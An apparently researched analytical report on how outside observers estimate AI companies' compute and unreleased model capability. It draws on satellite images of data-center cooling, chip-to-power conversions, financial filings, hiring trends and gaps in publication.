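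Permits and grid requests describe plans, and plans change. Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025, for example. Satellite images show what a company has actually installed, and cooling equipment is the most useful thing in them, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat that the operator has to remove. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which predicts a unit's capacity from its type, size and fans. The calculation is then

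IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity that the servers, networking and storage can draw. Epoch AI estimates a facility's total power by multiplying its IT power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and by 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence for a site. The added overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies.

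The images show a Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-meter fans. The model gives 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling capacity. A permit for the same building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

Few sites can be checked this closely. Based on product specifications, the true capacity could be half or twice the model's figure, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Where Epoch AI had another estimate for comparison, the model's figure was 77% to 118% of that estimate. But the model had been tuned on some of the same reference data, so Epoch AI's wider error estimate is a better guide. Epoch AI expects 80% of the model's IT power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

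Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. When Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower model to the Fairwater site, it got 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. It later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers. Using several sources reduces this risk. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six estimates of total power per building ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

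Satellite images can also test a company's claims about capacity. When Elon Musk announced that xAI's Colossus 2 data center in Memphis had reached 1 GW, an Epoch AI image showed only about 350 MW of cooling, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has since reported a combined capacity of about 1.0 GW for Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 on 31 March 2026. Colossus 1 accounts for 340 MW of that, which leaves about 660 MW for Colossus 2, well below the figure Musk had announced.

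### From megawatts to chips at Colossus 2

Colossus 2 grew quickly after that. On 12 August 2026 Epoch AI put it at 946 MW of IT power and 1.112 million H100-equivalents. Having both figures makes the site a good example for converting between power and computing capacity.

1. Find the power per chip. In the most common servers, Epoch AI allows 1,833 watts for each Nvidia GB200 and 1,944 for each GB300, including a share of the server's other parts. Equipment outside the servers adds about 14%, which brings the totals to 2,090 and 2,216 watts.
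2. Find the mix of chips. SpaceX's stock-market filings list 110,000 GB200s, 110,000 GB300s and at least 220,000 more GB300s on the way, as reported in The Decoder's *SpaceX's ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs*. With all of them installed, a quarter of the chips are GB200s, and the average is about 2,185 watts.
3. Divide the site's power by the power per chip: 946 million watts ÷ 2,185 watts ≈ 433,000 chips.
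4. Convert to H100-equivalents. Each of these chips is worth about 2.53 H100s at peak speed, so the site holds 433,000 × 2.53 ≈ 1.10 million.

The result is within 2% of Epoch AI's figure, but this confirms the arithmetic more than the size of the site. Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* derives about 830 MW of server power from the company filing, and adding 14% gives 946 MW, so the power figure probably came from the chips. The equipment on the ground provides independent evidence. In June 2026 the site had enough cooling for about 850 MW of IT power and enough turbines for about 900, both within about 10% of 946.

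Two mistakes in the conversion would matter more. An analyst who assumed that the site used H100s, at about 1,453 watts each, would get 651,000 H100-equivalents instead of 1.1 million. An analyst who mistook 946 MW for the power of the whole facility would first divide by 1.4 and get about 780,000. News reports often give a figure in megawatts without specifying whether it covers the whole facility.

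Estimates for a site also depend on their date. Another Epoch AI page, undated, lists Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW, perhaps because it includes a later phase. The data firm Cleanview counts roughly 550,000 chips at the site, which would need about 1.2 GW. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 1,531 MW in early 2027.

The cost of a site provides a rough cross-check. Epoch AI assumes that a data center costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including $26 billion for servers and networking. At that rate, Colossus 2 cost about $36 billion. A company suspected of secretly building such a site must therefore have raised or borrowed a similar amount.

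### How much of the hardware analysts have located

Estimates of how much AI hardware analysts have traced vary widely. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimated that its dataset held 10% to 20% of the capacity of all AI supercomputers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI had identified the sites of 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to the companies that own them. By these figures, analysts knew the owner but not the location of at least 12.6 million. The paper calls the units chips, but they are probably H100-equivalents, the unit that Epoch AI uses.

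The share with a known location has grown since. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 45% of the world's working AI capacity on 6 November 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 78%. The interval is wide partly because the world total is also an estimate. The database gives priority to large sites and to those that opened in 2024 or later, most of which are in the United States, so the missing capacity is disproportionately at small, older and non-US sites.

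An outsider watching one site sees more of a company's hardware if that hardware is concentrated. Anthropic's Indiana campus held about 40% of the company's estimated capacity at the end of 2025. OpenAI's hardware was more dispersed. Its Abilene site had about 250,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025, about a seventh of OpenAI's total of 1.74 million three months later.

### Small sites and concealment

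Detection gets much harder below about 10 MW, which is enough to power roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. A 10 MW data center needs cooling towers or a large chiller plant, although its computers fit into about 2,000 square meters. Few ordinary buildings that small have such equipment. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

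A site with a tenth as many chips can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. One with a hundredth as many fits into a 12-meter container whose cooling units look like ordinary air conditioning. Electricity records also become less useful as sites get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, and millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as the smallest of these.

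The 10 MW threshold is uncertain. It comes from one researcher's program for recognizing data centers in satellite images, which found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it. Four misses are too few to show where detection fails, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort or secret intelligence might find smaller sites. Some large sites are also hard to measure. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips but have no obvious fans outside.

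None of this accounts for deliberate concealment. If operators do try to hide sites, Koopmanschap and Barten think that even those with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out, though the larger ones would be difficult to hide. Their rough upper bound on a hidden cluster is the number of chips that nobody can trace to an owner, on the order of a million. That bound reflects supply, but a million H100-equivalents in one place would also need almost as much power as Colossus 2, so anyone hiding that many would have to spread them across several sites.

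Hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents at small sites would be expensive and difficult for a company. Using GB300s, it would need about 40,000 chips and 88 MW, and would spend $3.3 billion at Epoch AI's average cost. To stay below 10 MW per site, it would need nine sites, each with its own staff, power supply and lease. Training a single model across them would be harder because data moves more slowly between buildings than within one, although Koopmanschap and Barten expect better training methods to reduce this problem. In the United States the company would also have to avoid or falsify permits. Any employee could expose the company, and a listed company would have to hide billions of dollars from its investors.

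An AI company would gain little from hiding a data center, because it can rent computing power from a cloud provider, and the two can legally keep secret which buildings the company uses. Epoch AI often can't tell who uses a site it has measured, or how much of it they use. The companies whose internal models concern outsiders most are much more likely to use a visible building secretly than to hide a building.

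A state has more ways to hide its hardware. It can keep permits and electricity records from the public and close its airspace to drones and survey planes, though not to satellites. It can also buy chips through intermediaries. In one indictment, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending at least $500 million worth of Nvidia servers to China.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to devices that monitor the chips, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. They note that the value of whistleblowing depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A large hidden site needs more people than a small one, so it is more exposed to informers as well as to satellites.

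### What power data cannot show

Even a perfect measurement of a site gives only its maximum capacity. Epoch AI's estimates of the chips available to each company don't model how heavily the company uses them, and some chips may be idle or under repair. Cooling equipment and generators are sized for peak load, so they look the same from above on a busy day as on a quiet one. Thermal drone footage can help show when a site has started operating, but not what fraction of its chips is busy over a month.

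Knowing who owns a site doesn't identify who uses it either. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* reports that in May 2026 Anthropic took over all of that site's capacity, 276,000 H100-equivalents, although SpaceXAI owns the chips. Anyone who had credited those chips to SpaceXAI's own models would have been wrong from that month on, and satellite images would not have shown the change. Colossus 2 has three users, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the coding company Cursor, and outsiders don't know exactly how they divide it. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* marks Google DeepMind as only a "speculative" user of that site.

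Knowing which company uses a set of chips doesn't identify the model running on them. A company can use the same chips in the same week for a public model, an unreleased one and a training run. OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025.

In principle, outsiders might be able to tell training from serving by the pattern of a site's electricity use. During a training run, thousands of chips compute and exchange data in step, around the clock, so their load should stay high and fluctuate together. Customers send most of their requests during waking hours, so the load from serving them should rise and fall over the day.

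In practice the contrast is probably much weaker. Koopmanschap and Barten describe data centers in general as having a high, flat load with little difference between day and night. Operators have good reason to fill quiet hours with research or jobs that customers don't need at once. Much of post-training also resembles serving, because the model generates many answers for the company to score. If several companies share a site, its meter records their combined load.

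Baker and colleagues list predicting the physical signature of an AI workload, such as its power use, as an unsolved research problem, even for inspectors who could put sensors inside the data center. Outsiders rarely see detailed electricity records, and those records may not reflect what the chips are doing. According to Cleanview, Colossus 1 has batteries with about 120 MW of capacity, which can smooth the site's demand on the grid. Colossus 2 had no utility supply when the firm examined it because it ran on its own gas turbines, so a search of grid records would have missed the largest known AI data center in the world.

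Even a reliable way to separate training from serving would not reveal internal deployment. When employees use an unreleased model to write code or run experiments, the chips serve it just as they serve a public model to customers, and the load on the site could look the same.

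## Why the same hardware can yield very different models

An analyst who knows how many chips a company has can estimate how large a model it could have trained. The usual measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into a model:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 H100s for 90 days. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second at most. Utilization is the fraction of that peak the chips achieve in practice, and it is well below 100% because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. At 35% utilization, and with about 7.8 million seconds in 90 days, the run uses

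100,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7.8 million ≈ 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP

The H100's peak speed for 16-bit numbers, which developers have commonly used in training, is half its peak speed for 8-bit numbers, so an analyst who confuses the two formats will be wrong by a factor of two. The type of chip is also often uncertain. Epoch AI could identify the chips behind only 64 of 88 frontier models, and it found that developers kept using recent chip designs to train frontier models for a median of 3.9 years after the chips were released.

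The formula can also convert operations into money. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) divide a model's training compute by the operations a chip performs in an hour, then multiply by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per hour. At those prices, the example run's 216 million chip-hours would cost $324 million to $648 million. That is about what a real frontier run cost in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train.

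### The factors an outsider has to guess

Companies rarely disclose what share of their chips they give to their largest run, but their spending offers some evidence. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Denain and Wu estimate that only 9.6% of that went to the final training runs of released models, and the rest to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models.

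An analyst can turn this percentage into a share of the fleet. Suppose a company uses half of its chips for research, as OpenAI did in 2025, and final runs take 10% of that half. Final runs then use 5% of the fleet's chip-hours over a year. If the company uses all of those hours for a single three-month run, the run occupies 20% of the fleet during those months. If the company divides them among four three-month runs, each occupies 5%. The Chinese developer MiniMax spent 22.6% of its research computing budget on final runs. At that rate, a single three-month run would occupy 45% of the fleet in this example.

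The size of a company's largest site does not limit a training run either. Lockwood reports in *GPT 4.5* that OpenAI's chief system architect said no single cluster had enough computing power for GPT-4.5, so the company trained the model across several.

The length of a run matters as much as the number of chips, since doubling either one doubles the compute. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic told investors its runs may span weeks or months. Epoch AI finds that the length of frontier runs has grown about 1.4x a year since 2020, but it expects this growth to stop at around 8.6 months, because a company that waits can start with better algorithms and cheaper chips. If these improve at a combined continuous rate g, the best length for a run with a fixed deadline is 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve 3x a year and hardware price-performance 1.35x, or 4.05x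 combined. The natural logarithm of 4.05 is 1.4, so g is 1.4 per year and 1/g is 8.6 months. Epoch AI's interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months. On the same 100,000 chips, a run of 8.6 months would use 7.9 × 10^26 FLOP, almost three times as much as the 90-day run.

For pretraining, Denain and Wu assume utilization of 15% to 35%. They chose these values for the H800, a version of the H100 with slower memory and slower links between chips, so H100s may reach somewhat higher utilization. At 15%, the example run would use only 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

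Reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model attempts problems and learns from its successes, makes the count harder to interpret. The chips spend most of this stage generating attempts, which uses them less efficiently than pretraining. Denain and Wu give a utilization of 5% to 20% in their main text but 1% to 10% in their simulation appendix, so even their own estimate is unsettled. If the example company used its chips for reinforcement learning at 10% utilization, it would perform 7.8 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. That is less than a third of the pretraining figure at the same cost, but the resulting model could still be better.

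The same hardware can yield very different models because training methods affect how much compute a given level of performance requires. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), developers typically spent 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training until about September 2024. They then found ways to train models to reason at length, which cut the pretraining compute needed for a given level of performance to roughly a tenth. In Epoch AI's example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same result with $20 million and $2 million. Epoch AI treats the factor of ten as a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies with the benchmark.

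Reasoning was a large gain in algorithmic efficiency, the amount of capability a developer gets from each operation. Efficiency rises as researchers find better model designs, data and training methods. Epoch AI estimates that it grows 3x a year, with a range of 2x to 6x. If a company's private methods are a year ahead of everyone else's, its training run of 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP could match a rival's run of 5.4 × 10^26 to 1.6 × 10^27.

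Even that range may be too narrow for a particular company at a given time, because progress is uneven. The research behind OpenAI's o1 was probably about ten months old when the model came out. If the methods were already working for part of that time, OpenAI had an internal advantage of up to 10x that counting its chips could not have revealed. An analyst could reasonably allow for anything from 1x, for a company with no unpublished advantage, to 50x, for one with a 10x breakthrough on top of a year of fast ordinary progress.

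### Carrying the ranges through

The table starts from the earlier example, in which a company with a million H100-equivalents uses 10% of them for its largest run. The run lasts 90 days at 35% utilization and uses 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP. Each row changes only one factor. The last two rows give the compute that a rival using public methods would need to match the result.

| Factor | Range | Resulting compute (10^26 FLOP) | High ÷ low |
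|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the fleet | 0.7 to 1.4 million | 1.9 to 3.8 | 2 |
| Share given to the largest run | 5% to 45% | 1.4 to 12 | 9 |
| Length of the run | 45 to 260 days | 1.4 to 7.9 | 6 |
| Utilization | 15% to 35% | 1.2 to 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Unpublished algorithms, narrow range | 2x to 6x | 5.4 to 16 | 3 |
| Unpublished algorithms, wide range | 1x to 50x | 2.7 to 136 | 50 |

The estimates would differ by a factor of about 240 if every physical factor were at its low or its high end at once, which is very unlikely. Treating the four physical ranges as independent 90% intervals gives a combined range of about 20x from bottom to top. The share of chips given to the largest run accounts for a little over half of the variance on a log scale, and the run's length for about a third. Fleet size, which analysts work hard to establish, accounts for about 5%. These proportions depend on the ranges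 chosen. The true range may be somewhat narrower than 20x, because a company that trains for longer will probably use a smaller share of its chips.

Adding the narrow range for algorithms widens the total uncertainty only to about 25x, and the share of the fleet remains the largest source of error. With the wide range, the total is about 140x, and algorithms account for more than 60% of the variance. The wide range suits this problem better because unpublished methods are part of what separates the best internal models from the best public ones.

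A 20x range is much larger than the gap analysts are trying to measure. According to Epoch AI, most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, so their compute grew by at most about 1.6x a year. Algorithms improve 3x a year, which brings the combined growth to less than 5x a year. At that rate, 20x is about two years of progress, or 27 ECI points, whereas release lags of one to four months imply a gap of only 1 to 5 points.

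### How companies divide their computing

The best public evidence on the share of computing that goes to final training runs comes from companies' financial accounts. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai published theirs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Because both companies also publish most of their models, Denain and Wu could estimate what each model cost to train and compare this with total research spending.

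MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing over a year, and Z.ai spent $216 million. Final training runs accounted for 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. MiniMax's share depends heavily on its Hailuo video models. Excluding their final runs lowers it to about 12%, but this is too low because Denain and Wu could not also remove Hailuo's experiments from the total.

Companies behind the frontier may need fewer experiments because they can copy what works, and so may spend a larger share of their money on final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern and Z.ai doesn't, but three companies are too few to settle the question. Experiments also tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

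Denain and Wu counted only released models as final runs, so they would have counted the training of an unreleased model as an experiment. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on everything except final runs. A secret run that cost as much as all of its released models combined would have used about a ninth of that money.

Anthropic's accounts are newer and much larger. The company published its prospectus, the document that a company must file before it sells shares to the public, on 26 October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* used it to estimate how Anthropic divides its computing:

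| Computing expense | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All computing and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

At least 66% of the money in the first half of 2026 therefore went to training, research and internal use, up from about 52% a year earlier. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, based on press reports, therefore looks plausible. It put training at about 60% of Anthropic's computing budget in 2025.

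The last row of the table is too broad for estimating the internal frontier. It covers both training and the computing that Anthropic's staff use when they run Claude, so a rise could mean a bigger model, more experiments or heavier internal deployment. Anthropic described its hardware as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and did not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving. The example run, at $324 million to $648 million, would take 5% to 11% of the $5.93 billion, and nothing in the accounts would distinguish it from ordinary experiments.

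Customer demand also affects how a company divides its computing between serving and other uses. Anthropic told investors that demand for its models consistently exceeds the computing it has available. Serving might therefore have taken a larger share if the company had owned more chips, and a low share of spending on serving isn't evidence that Anthropic was holding chips back for a secret project.

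When analysts estimate hardware from spending, price changes can distort the trend from one quarter to the next. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the whole first half. But Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that about $5 billion of that quarter's computing came under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than long-term ones. If short-term chips cost twice as much, the $10 billion would have bought only what $7.5 billion buys at long-term prices, and an analyst who ignored the difference would overestimate the hardware by a third.

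Future commitments are even less informative about present models. Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing, in its amendment of 10 November. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that only $70.7 billion of this falls due in the year to September 2027, and much of the rest extends through 2045.

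OpenAI has published nothing comparable. It filed confidentially for a listing and has postponed it to 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. The journalist Ed Zitron made its audited accounts for 2025 public, and the Financial Times verified them. They include costs of $34 billion, close to half of them paid to Microsoft, according to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The payments to Microsoft are close to the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing that year, but they may cover other things, and OpenAI also rents from other suppliers. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, with no breakdown by use.

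Accounts of how companies divide their compute may eventually matter less if companies publish the division directly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) reports three measurements, including compute allocation, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor them from inside the company. Outsiders can't compare companies on compute allocation until others publish it too.

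A company can also have the hardware ready for a training run and decide not to start it. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. An outsider who knew exactly how many chips Anthropic had and made the usual assumptions about run length would have inferred a model that didn't exist yet.

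### How well compute predicts capability

Each generation of OpenAI's models from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pretraining, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large model, in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 probably used less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 did better at many useful tasks, including coding and search.

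According to Epoch AI, OpenAI could improve its models most cheaply through post-training, but did not yet know how to do this at GPT-4.5's size. Experiments take longer and cost more on a larger model, and OpenAI also needed good training problems and data. Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, so OpenAI had little time. Josh You told Transformer that he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. A smaller base model with much more post-training was faster to build. It may also have been cheaper to run, but Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered.

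GPT-4.5's price suggests how expensive its size was. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens, 15 times as much as for GPT-4o, and $150 per million output tokens, 10 times as much. Ranking OpenAI's models by training compute or by price would have put GPT-4.5 above GPT-5.

A line fitted to compute and ECI scores can be badly wrong for the same reason. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Suppose GPT-5's final run used three times as much compute as Sonnet's. A line through the two points would rise 42 points for every tenfold increase in compute. If GPT-4.5 used twice as much compute as GPT-5, the line would put it at about 163, level with Claude Fable 5, the top-scoring model in September 2026. That estimate is wrong because methods also improved between Sonnet and GPT-5, and the fit treats all of that improvement as an effect of compute.

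Compute predicts capability much better when the methods stay the same. In 2024 Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a blog post by tmychow, uses them to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute, on the assumption that Meta's methods hardly changed. It then predicts how much better than GPT-4 a model with ten times the pretraining compute should be. GPT-4.5 matched the prediction or slightly exceeded it. This is one comparison on a personal blog, and it applies a trend from Meta's models to OpenAI's. Still, it suggests that pretraining was still working and that GPT-4.5 disappointed people because a cheaper way to improve models had appeared.

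Counting only the final training run leaves out the compute used for research and experiments. OpenAI's total spending on research computing, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so Epoch AI thinks that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5. Total research compute may therefore track capability better than the size of any one run, and companies' financial accounts report something close to it. Epoch AI also points out that a developer might use a large model to generate training data for a smaller one, and it is debatable whether the larger model's compute should count toward the smaller model's total. If the company never releases the larger model, the public model's training compute also understates the company's internal capability.

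Epoch AI did not expect the GPT-5 pattern to last. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training would soon take up much of the training compute, and increasing it further would require larger training runs overall. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, though it noted that shortages of good data or training problems might prevent this.

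### What compute still rules out

The uncertainty is much smaller when an analyst estimates only the largest training run a company could have done. A company that put a million H100-equivalents on one run for 8.6 months, at 35% utilization, would reach about 8 × 10^27 FLOP. This calculation assumes the run uses the whole fleet, so the share assigned to it is no longer uncertain, and the run's length has an economic limit. The remaining uncertainty is mostly in the number of chips and how well the company uses them.

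The limit is most useful for small companies. MiniMax rented all of its research computing, so the $141 million in its accounts covers all of it. At $1.50 an hour and 35% utilization, that would have bought about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, less than half the example run. MiniMax therefore could not have secretly trained a model of that size, even if it had cancelled every experiment. Better algorithms might have made its model more capable than that amount of compute suggests, but they would not have increased the compute it could buy.

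The same calculation makes GPT-5's break with the earlier trend less surprising. At the end of 2024, OpenAI had very roughly 400,000 H100-equivalents. A pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied all of them for about 83 days at 35% utilization, leaving none for customers or experiments. An outsider who did this calculation in early 2025 would have had good reason to doubt that the next model would be 100 times larger than GPT-4.

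Compute is also harder to fake than most other evidence. A company chooses which benchmark results to publish and how to describe its unreleased models, but it can train only on chips it has bought or rented. Anthropic's suppliers include Google, Amazon and Microsoft, listed companies that report their own side of these deals to investors. A company that misstates its costs in a prospectus also risks lawsuits and regulatory penalties.

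For the largest companies, the limit has become less restrictive. Epoch AI noted in 2025 that companies had kept building data centers while the compute used to train leading models grew slowly, so they had more hardware relative to the size of their runs. If that is still true, the leading developers could train a model several times larger than any they have released without acquiring more chips or changing their total spending on computing.

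## Hiring, publications and product releases as evidence

Chips now only loosely limit what the largest companies can build. Within that limit, what a company builds depends on its staff, and outsiders can see part of their work through the company's hiring, its papers and how often it releases products. This evidence is easy to collect because most of it is on public websites. It also changes for reasons unrelated to any unreleased model, so an analyst needs to know what each kind measures and what else affects it.

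### Hiring

Analysts collect job advertisements from company websites and estimate headcount from profiles on professional networks such as LinkedIn. Both counts are inexact. One advertisement can represent a single vacancy or twenty, and companies leave old ones online to gather applications. People are slow to update their profiles when they change jobs, and contractors may list a client as their employer. OpenAI and Anthropic also give the title "member of technical staff" to both engineers and researchers, so the title doesn't show how many of each they employ.

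Recruitment takes months, so job advertisements are better evidence of a company's plans than of the models it has today. A company that suddenly looks for electrical engineers and construction managers probably intends to build data centers. One that advertises for someone to test whether models can plan laboratory work probably expects to have such a model soon, but may not have one yet.

A fall in the hiring of junior engineers seems to be more direct evidence of internal capability, though publicly available coding tools could produce the same fall. Companies often give junior engineers small, well-specified coding tasks, which AI agents handle best. A company whose unreleased model did those tasks reliably would need fewer junior staff, and its managers would know this before anyone outside did.

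*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company with several hundred engineers and unlimited access to commercial AI coding tools. Adopting AI raised the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before merging, by 27% for ordinary engineers, 42% for senior engineers and 39% for the more senior "staff" grade. The differences between grades were not statistically significant, so those figures alone would give the company no particular reason to stop hiring juniors. But the load on each reviewer doubled, and a company short of reviewers has good reason to prefer experienced recruits. Public tools can therefore shift hiring away from juniors even if they don't replace any junior engineers.

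The company's engineering staff also seems to have grown. Its monthly volume of pull requests rose 3.1x while the number per active developer rose 2.09x, so the number of people submitting them must have increased by about half. Some of the additional people were probably managers who had begun to write code with AI, since managers' output rose the most. An outsider would still have been wrong to infer from the growing headcount that AI did little of the work there.

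Cost, remote work and reorganization could also reduce junior advertisements at an AI company. Each explanation predicts something else that an analyst can check:

| Explanation for fewer junior advertisements | What else should happen |
|---|---|
| An unreleased model does junior work | The fall is larger than at similar firms that have only public tools |
| Public coding tools do junior work, or make reviewers scarce | Similar firms advertise fewer junior jobs too |
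| The company is saving money, or spending it on chips instead | Advertisements also fall for sales, support and senior roles |
| The company hires remotely or opens offices elsewhere | The same jobs appear in other cities or countries |
| The company reorganizes teams or renames jobs | Titles change while headcount stays about the same |

Many companies also recruit graduates in yearly rounds, so it is safer to compare a month with the same month a year earlier.

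Comparing the company with similar firms is the most useful of these checks. Suppose advertisements for junior jobs fall by 40% in a year at an AI company and by 35% at software firms that buy its tools. Only the five-point difference needs an explanation specific to the AI company, and one cancelled graduate program could account for it. An analyst might judge a 40% fall to be 50% likely if the company has a model a generation ahead and 40% likely if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is then 1.25, which would raise a 20% estimate that the company has such a model to 24%.

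Reassignments are more specific, because they involve named people. If several specialists in one subject change teams within a month, the company has probably changed its priorities, though the new project may have produced nothing yet. Departures are harder to interpret. Staff who have seen an impressive unreleased model have a financial reason to stay, because their shares may rise in value, but some may be alarmed enough to leave. People also resign because of rival offers, quarrels or plans for a start-up. Unless an analyst can predict whether a strong internal model would raise or lower the number of departures, that number alone is very weak evidence. A departing employee's statements to the press are usually better evidence than the resignation.

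### Missing papers

The best-known inference from missing publications dates from 1942, when Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from recent foreign journals. Flyorov, who had co-discovered spontaneous fission, concluded that Western scientists were working on nuclear weapons and had classified the results. He wrote to Stalin recommending that the Soviet Union resume its nuclear research and start work on a bomb. The authorities recalled him from the front in 1943, after Soviet intelligence had confirmed the Western work, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*.

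Physicists had begun keeping their work secret on their own initiative. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) recounts how the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard tried in early 1939 to persuade colleagues to hold back results on chain reactions. Under his group's plan, authors would still send papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately.

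The plan failed that spring, largely because Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris had already published evidence that fission releases neutrons and did not want to stop publishing. The group doubted that everyone would keep to such a pact, and feared that if rivals published first, it would struggle to raise money for nuclear power. Censorship was not fairly complete until more than a year later. By then physicists had more to hide, because in spring 1940 they had worked out that carbon could be used in a reactor, that reactors could make plutonium, and that it was possible to separate enough uranium-235 for a bomb. None of them published these results.

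Flyorov's inference was strong for three reasons. Fission had been a busy subject in 1939, so the lack of papers was very unusual. Laboratories in several countries had stopped publishing on it, which a single group's change of plan couldn't explain. And he knew the field well enough to expect further papers. The war was another possible explanation, since many physicists had moved to other military work, but that would probably have reduced publication in the rest of physics too.

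Western physicists' silence about fission was much weaker evidence of how far the West had got. They stopped publishing when they came to believe that the results were dangerous, about two years before the US Army took over the American bomb project and five years before the first test. Likewise, a company that stops publishing on a subject shows that it considers the subject valuable, but it may be years from a working system, or the work may fail.

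### When silence is normal

A company's silence on a subject is weaker evidence of a secret breakthrough if the company seldom publishes on it anyway. A simple model can show how much weaker. If papers on the subject appear independently at an average rate of λ per quarter, the chance of a quarter with none is e^(−λ). Suppose that a company with a secret breakthrough stops publishing on the subject 90% of the time, and that a company without one stops 10% of the time for some other reason, such as a new policy or the loss of a team. Otherwise, both publish at the usual rate.

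| Usual papers per quarter | Chance of a silent quarter with a breakthrough | Chance without one | Likelihood ratio | A 20% estimate becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 90% | 10% | 8.8 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 96% | 65% | 1.5 | 27% |

If a company averages six papers a quarter on a subject, a quarter with none is almost impossible by chance, so the strength of the evidence depends on how often companies stop publishing for reasons other than secrecy. If that happens 30% of the time rather than 10%, the likelihood ratio falls from 8.8 to 3. At an average of half a paper a quarter, chance alone explains most silences. An analyst who followed 50 such subjects at a company with no secrets would find about 32 of them silent in any given quarter, and could easily mistake one for a sign of secret work.

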